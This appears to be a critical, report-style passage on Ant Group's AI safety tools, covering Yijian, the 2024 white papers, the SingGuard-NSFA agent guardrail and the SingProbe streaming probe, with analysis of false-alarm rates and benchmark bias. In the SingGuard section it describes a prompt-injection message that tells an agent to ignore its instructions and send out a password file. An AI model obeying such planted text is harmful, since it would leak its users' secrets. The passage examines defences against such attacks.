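环球网 reported Ant's claim that Yijian 2.0 was the first platform to combine coverage of all data types with industrial use. A single earlier platform with both features would refute the claim, but Ant chose the features and did not define them precisely. It is therefore unclear whether a rival would count if it tested text and images but not tables, or if it had only one industrial customer. Being first would also be little evidence of the platform's accuracy.

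Ant's numerical claims included the million test cases, the 199 subcategories of risk and the tens of thousands of samples a day. A developer could have counted the questions in a test of their own model, but Ant kept the full library to itself, so nobody outside the company could tell how many questions were near-copies. The number of subcategories also depends on how finely the risks are divided. Leaks of phone numbers and home addresses, for example, could count as one subcategory or two.

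The results included the lower "risk rate" that Wang Weiqiang credited to cleaner training data. Ant left out the rates, the test questions and the rule for judging the answers, so an outsider could not repeat the measurement.

Free access to Yijian allowed developers to test its accuracy. A developer could connect a program that gives every question the same harmless reply, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Any privacy leak or illegal content that Yijian then reported would be a false alarm. The developer could also put 50 invented phone numbers in a model's training data, confirm that the model can reproduce them, and count how many Yijian extracts.

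Ant's launch announcements cite no such experiment. Neither they nor AntTech's posts about the 2024 white papers give an error rate for Yijian or Tianjian or report a test by an outside body. An independent test may still exist, for instance in a customer's files.

### Why the number of tests says little

The earlier hypothetical test had 10,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the safe answers instead of 2%, it would still catch 90 unsafe answers but would also flag 495 safe ones, so only about 15% of the flagged answers would actually be unsafe.

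With 100,000 questions, the judge would flag 900 answers correctly and 4,950 by mistake, so still only about 15% of its flags would be correct. The extra questions might uncover new kinds of fault, but the test would still report 5.85% of answers as unsafe when the true share is 1%.

The same problem affects claims of lower risk. If the developers retrain the model and halve its unsafe answers to 50 in 10,000, the judge correctly flags 45 of them and mistakenly flags about 498 safe answers. The reported total falls by only 7%, from 585 to 543, which understates the improvement.

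A reported risk rate can also fall when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the developers improve only the judge, so that it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers instead of 5%. The total flagged drops from 585 to 288, and the original model appears about half as risky as before. A company that reports a lower risk rate therefore has to show that it used the same judge both times and say how often that judge is wrong.

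### Users, partners and the 2024 white papers

Ant could point to more than its own announcements to support its claims. It offered free access, had partners with reputations to protect, and by mid-2024 could name users outside the company.

On 5 July 2024, Ant, Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Laboratory and others released a white paper on security practice for large models at WAIC. According to AntTech, more than 20 outside institutions in finance, healthcare and government had adopted Yitianjian. Shanghai First People's Hospital used it to keep generated content medically sound and protect privacy, and the government assistant GanFutong used it to screen for hundreds of content risks. In Ant's own Zhixiaobao, the security measures covered both training and conversations with users, and included checks for consistency and "financial value alignment".

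These examples are reasonable evidence that Yitianjian was a working product, but weaker evidence that it worked well. AntTech writes that the hospital used the technology to "eliminate critical risks", but does not say how many risks there were before or after. The protection for GanFutong could reportedly handle 500,000 attacks at once, but a filter with that capacity could still let one attack in ten through.

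A laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and Ant's Security Lab produced a second white paper that year. AntTech reports that they reviewed nearly 20 generative models, including GPT, LLaMA and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan. They divided evaluation into ethics, privacy, factuality and robustness, and described two approaches: measuring a model against set metrics and attacking it. They gave special attention to the use of Yijian and Tianjian to protect Zhixiaobao.

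Ant co-wrote both papers, so neither is an independent check. The partners' participation suggests that they took Ant's work seriously, but a public body can describe a co-author's product without testing it.

The closest thing to an outside test concerns Bailing. In *体验未来智能生活*, 金, 金 and 钱 (2024) of Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News* report a visit to Ant's stand at the Inclusion conference in September 2024. Staff there told them that the multimodal version of Bailing, which handles images and sound as well as text, had earned an "excellent" grade in a safety evaluation by CAICT. The grade is for the model, and the article does not mention Yijian or Tianjian, so any contribution they made to the result is unknown. CAICT was also still Ant's partner, and the two released a joint report at the same conference (AntTech, *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report*,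 2024).

### SingGuard-NSFA

Ant's AI Security Lab was more open in 2026. On 13 July it released SingGuard-NSFA, a guardrail (a filter that detects unsafe requests or answers) for AI agents, which can run code, open files and send messages. The lab published four versions of the model, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, along with a paper and test data.

A typical attack on an agent is a message that tells it to ignore its instructions, read a password file and send the contents to an outside address. In reasoning mode, the guardrail writes out an analysis and names the types of risk. Its other mode, classification, is much faster because it only calculates a score for each type.

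*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), by the lab's SingGuard Team, reports recall (R, the share of unsafe samples the guardrail catches) and precision (P, the share of its alarms that are correct). F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). The table shows results for the largest model in reasoning mode. The false-alarm column is calculated from the team's figures.

| Test set | Unsafe / safe samples | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Safe samples wrongly flagged (%) | F1 (%) | Best rival's F1 (%) |
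|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | 29,474 / 33,957 | 98.64 | 95.32 | 4.2 | 96.95 | 84.76 |
| Agent responses | 14,314 / 15,658 | 99.45 | 97.20 | 2.6 | 98.31 | 91.25 |
| Requests from other datasets | 2,315 / 1,120 | 97.58 | 85.76 | 33.5 | 91.29 | 84.67 |

In the last row, the model caught about 2,259 of the 2,315 unsafe requests. Since 85.76% of the requests it flagged were unsafe, it flagged about 2,634 in total, including about 375 safe ones, a third of the safe requests in that set. The F1 of 91.29% looks less impressive compared with the 80.5% that a filter blocking everything would score, because two thirds of the samples are unsafe.

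The rate would probably be much lower in everyday use, because the safe requests come from datasets about attacks, while many customers of an ordinary assistant only ask things like when a parcel will arrive.

The first two sets favour Ant's models. The team built these sets with the same list of risks and the same four-stage process as the training data, although it changed the prompts and removed near-duplicates. It used seven language models to decide the correct labels by vote, including two it had also used to check the training labels. Six of the ten rival guardrails were designed for a different job, filtering harmful content. The 9B model's lead over its best rival falls from 12.2 points to 6.6 on the requests from other datasets.

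The guardrail also examines only one message at a time. The team compared its list of 185 risk variants with three guides from OWASP, a software security organization. The list covers 8 of the 10 entries in one guide, 8 of 17 in another and 6 of 10 in the third. Most of the missing entries concern threats that cannot be detected from a single message, such as a failure that spreads from one agent to another.

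Ant Group (2026) announced that the 9B model could detect risks in about 50 milliseconds, and TechNode's *Ant Group unveils AI safety models for agents and multimodal systems* (2026) repeated the figure for the whole release. The team's paper reports 57 milliseconds for the 9B model in classification mode, but the reasoning mode, which produced the scores in the table, takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, depending on the model. Classification mode is nearly as good at telling safe requests from unsafe ones (an F1 of 96.36% on the first set) but worse at naming the type of risk. Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the test.

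### SingProbe

The lab released SingProbe on 16 September 2026, with code, models and a benchmark, according to 财经网's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全护栏SingProbe，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026). SingProbe uses hidden states, the internal values that a language model already calculates as it generates text, whereas most guardrails are separate models that must process the text again. A small added network turns these values into continuous scores for the intent of the question, the safety of the answer so far and the risk that the answer contains made-up information.

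This lets an application stop an answer halfway. An assistant might begin with a sensible explanation of investment funds, then in its fourth sentence tell the user how to send money to Golden Crane. If the user reads the answer as it appears, a check of the finished answer could come too late.

Training such a probe is difficult because most datasets label only whole answers. If every word of a harmful answer counts equally as harmful, the probe also learns to distrust the innocent opening. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by the lab's Sing Team, describes a way to give each token its own weight in the training error:

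$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{\beta p_s/T}}$$

Here p is the probe's current estimate that a token is risky, and T controls how sharply the weights differ. Early in training the estimates are similar, so β is close to 0 and every token counts about equally. As the estimates spread out, β rises towards 1 and the suspicious tokens count for more, so the harmful passage influences training more than the opening does.

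The team adapted SingProbe to 29 open models and measured less than 0.5% computing overhead. It reported that SingProbe, with Ant's Ling-3.0-flash as the base model, averaged an F1 of 86.74% on questions across six benchmarks, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the guardrail YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B. The team's results put SingProbe first on answers, with an average F1 of 87.28% across eight benchmarks, 1.24 points ahead of the best separate guardrail.

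It also measured false alarms on five collections of harmless material, including maths problems and programming tasks. SingProbe flagged 0.08% of the questions and 0.01% of the answers. At the second rate, the judge in the invented example would wrongly flag one safe answer instead of 495. But maths problems bear little resemblance to harmful requests, so harmless questions about medicines or fraud would be a harder test.

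SingProbe's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream in spotting the moment an answer turns unsafe depends on the benchmark. AUC, the measure used here, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. On the team's own SingStreamBench, SingProbe's AUC was 95.99%, against 88.96% for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. On FineHarm, which other researchers built, SingProbe and the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream both reached 95.49%.

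The team built SingStreamBench because it found many errors in FineHarm's labels and because the harmful part comes near the start in most existing datasets, so a guardrail can score well by reacting to the question alone. But the hand-checked core of SingStreamBench has only 210 samples.

In a medical trial, a version of the probe that intervenes in risky passages corrected 25.03% of a model's wrong answers, according to 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026). The article does not give the number of correct answers that the intervention made wrong.

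SingProbe also scores politically sensitive questions separately, and a foreign developer could ignore that score. This partly avoids Yijian's mixing of criteria, although SingProbe still gives answers a single score.

### The Yitianjian name after 2024

Ant probably stopped using the name Yitianjian in public after 2024. The latest known texts that use it discuss that year's white papers. Neither Ant's press release for SingGuard-NSFA nor the news reports on SingProbe by 智东西 and 财经网 mention the name. The lab may have reused ideas or data from the older tools, but none of these texts presents the 2026 models as versions of Yitianjian.

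The name Tianjian lasted longer. AntTech's *How AI Large Models Are Revolutionizing Multimodal Content Safety*, a post about a 2025 award, uses it for a platform that moderates Alipay's investment forum, live streams and short videos, which is close to its meaning in 2022.

By September 2026 Ant was promoting other security products. In 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026), Chen Liang, the technology chief of Ant's security group, discussed how to trust agents that shop and pay for people. Chen described KYA ("know your agent"), which checks whom an agent represents and what it may do, and ASL, which passes that information between agents. Ant had just launched a related service, APASS, which had more than a million connected agents, 110,000 of them active. The article includes no error rate for APASS.
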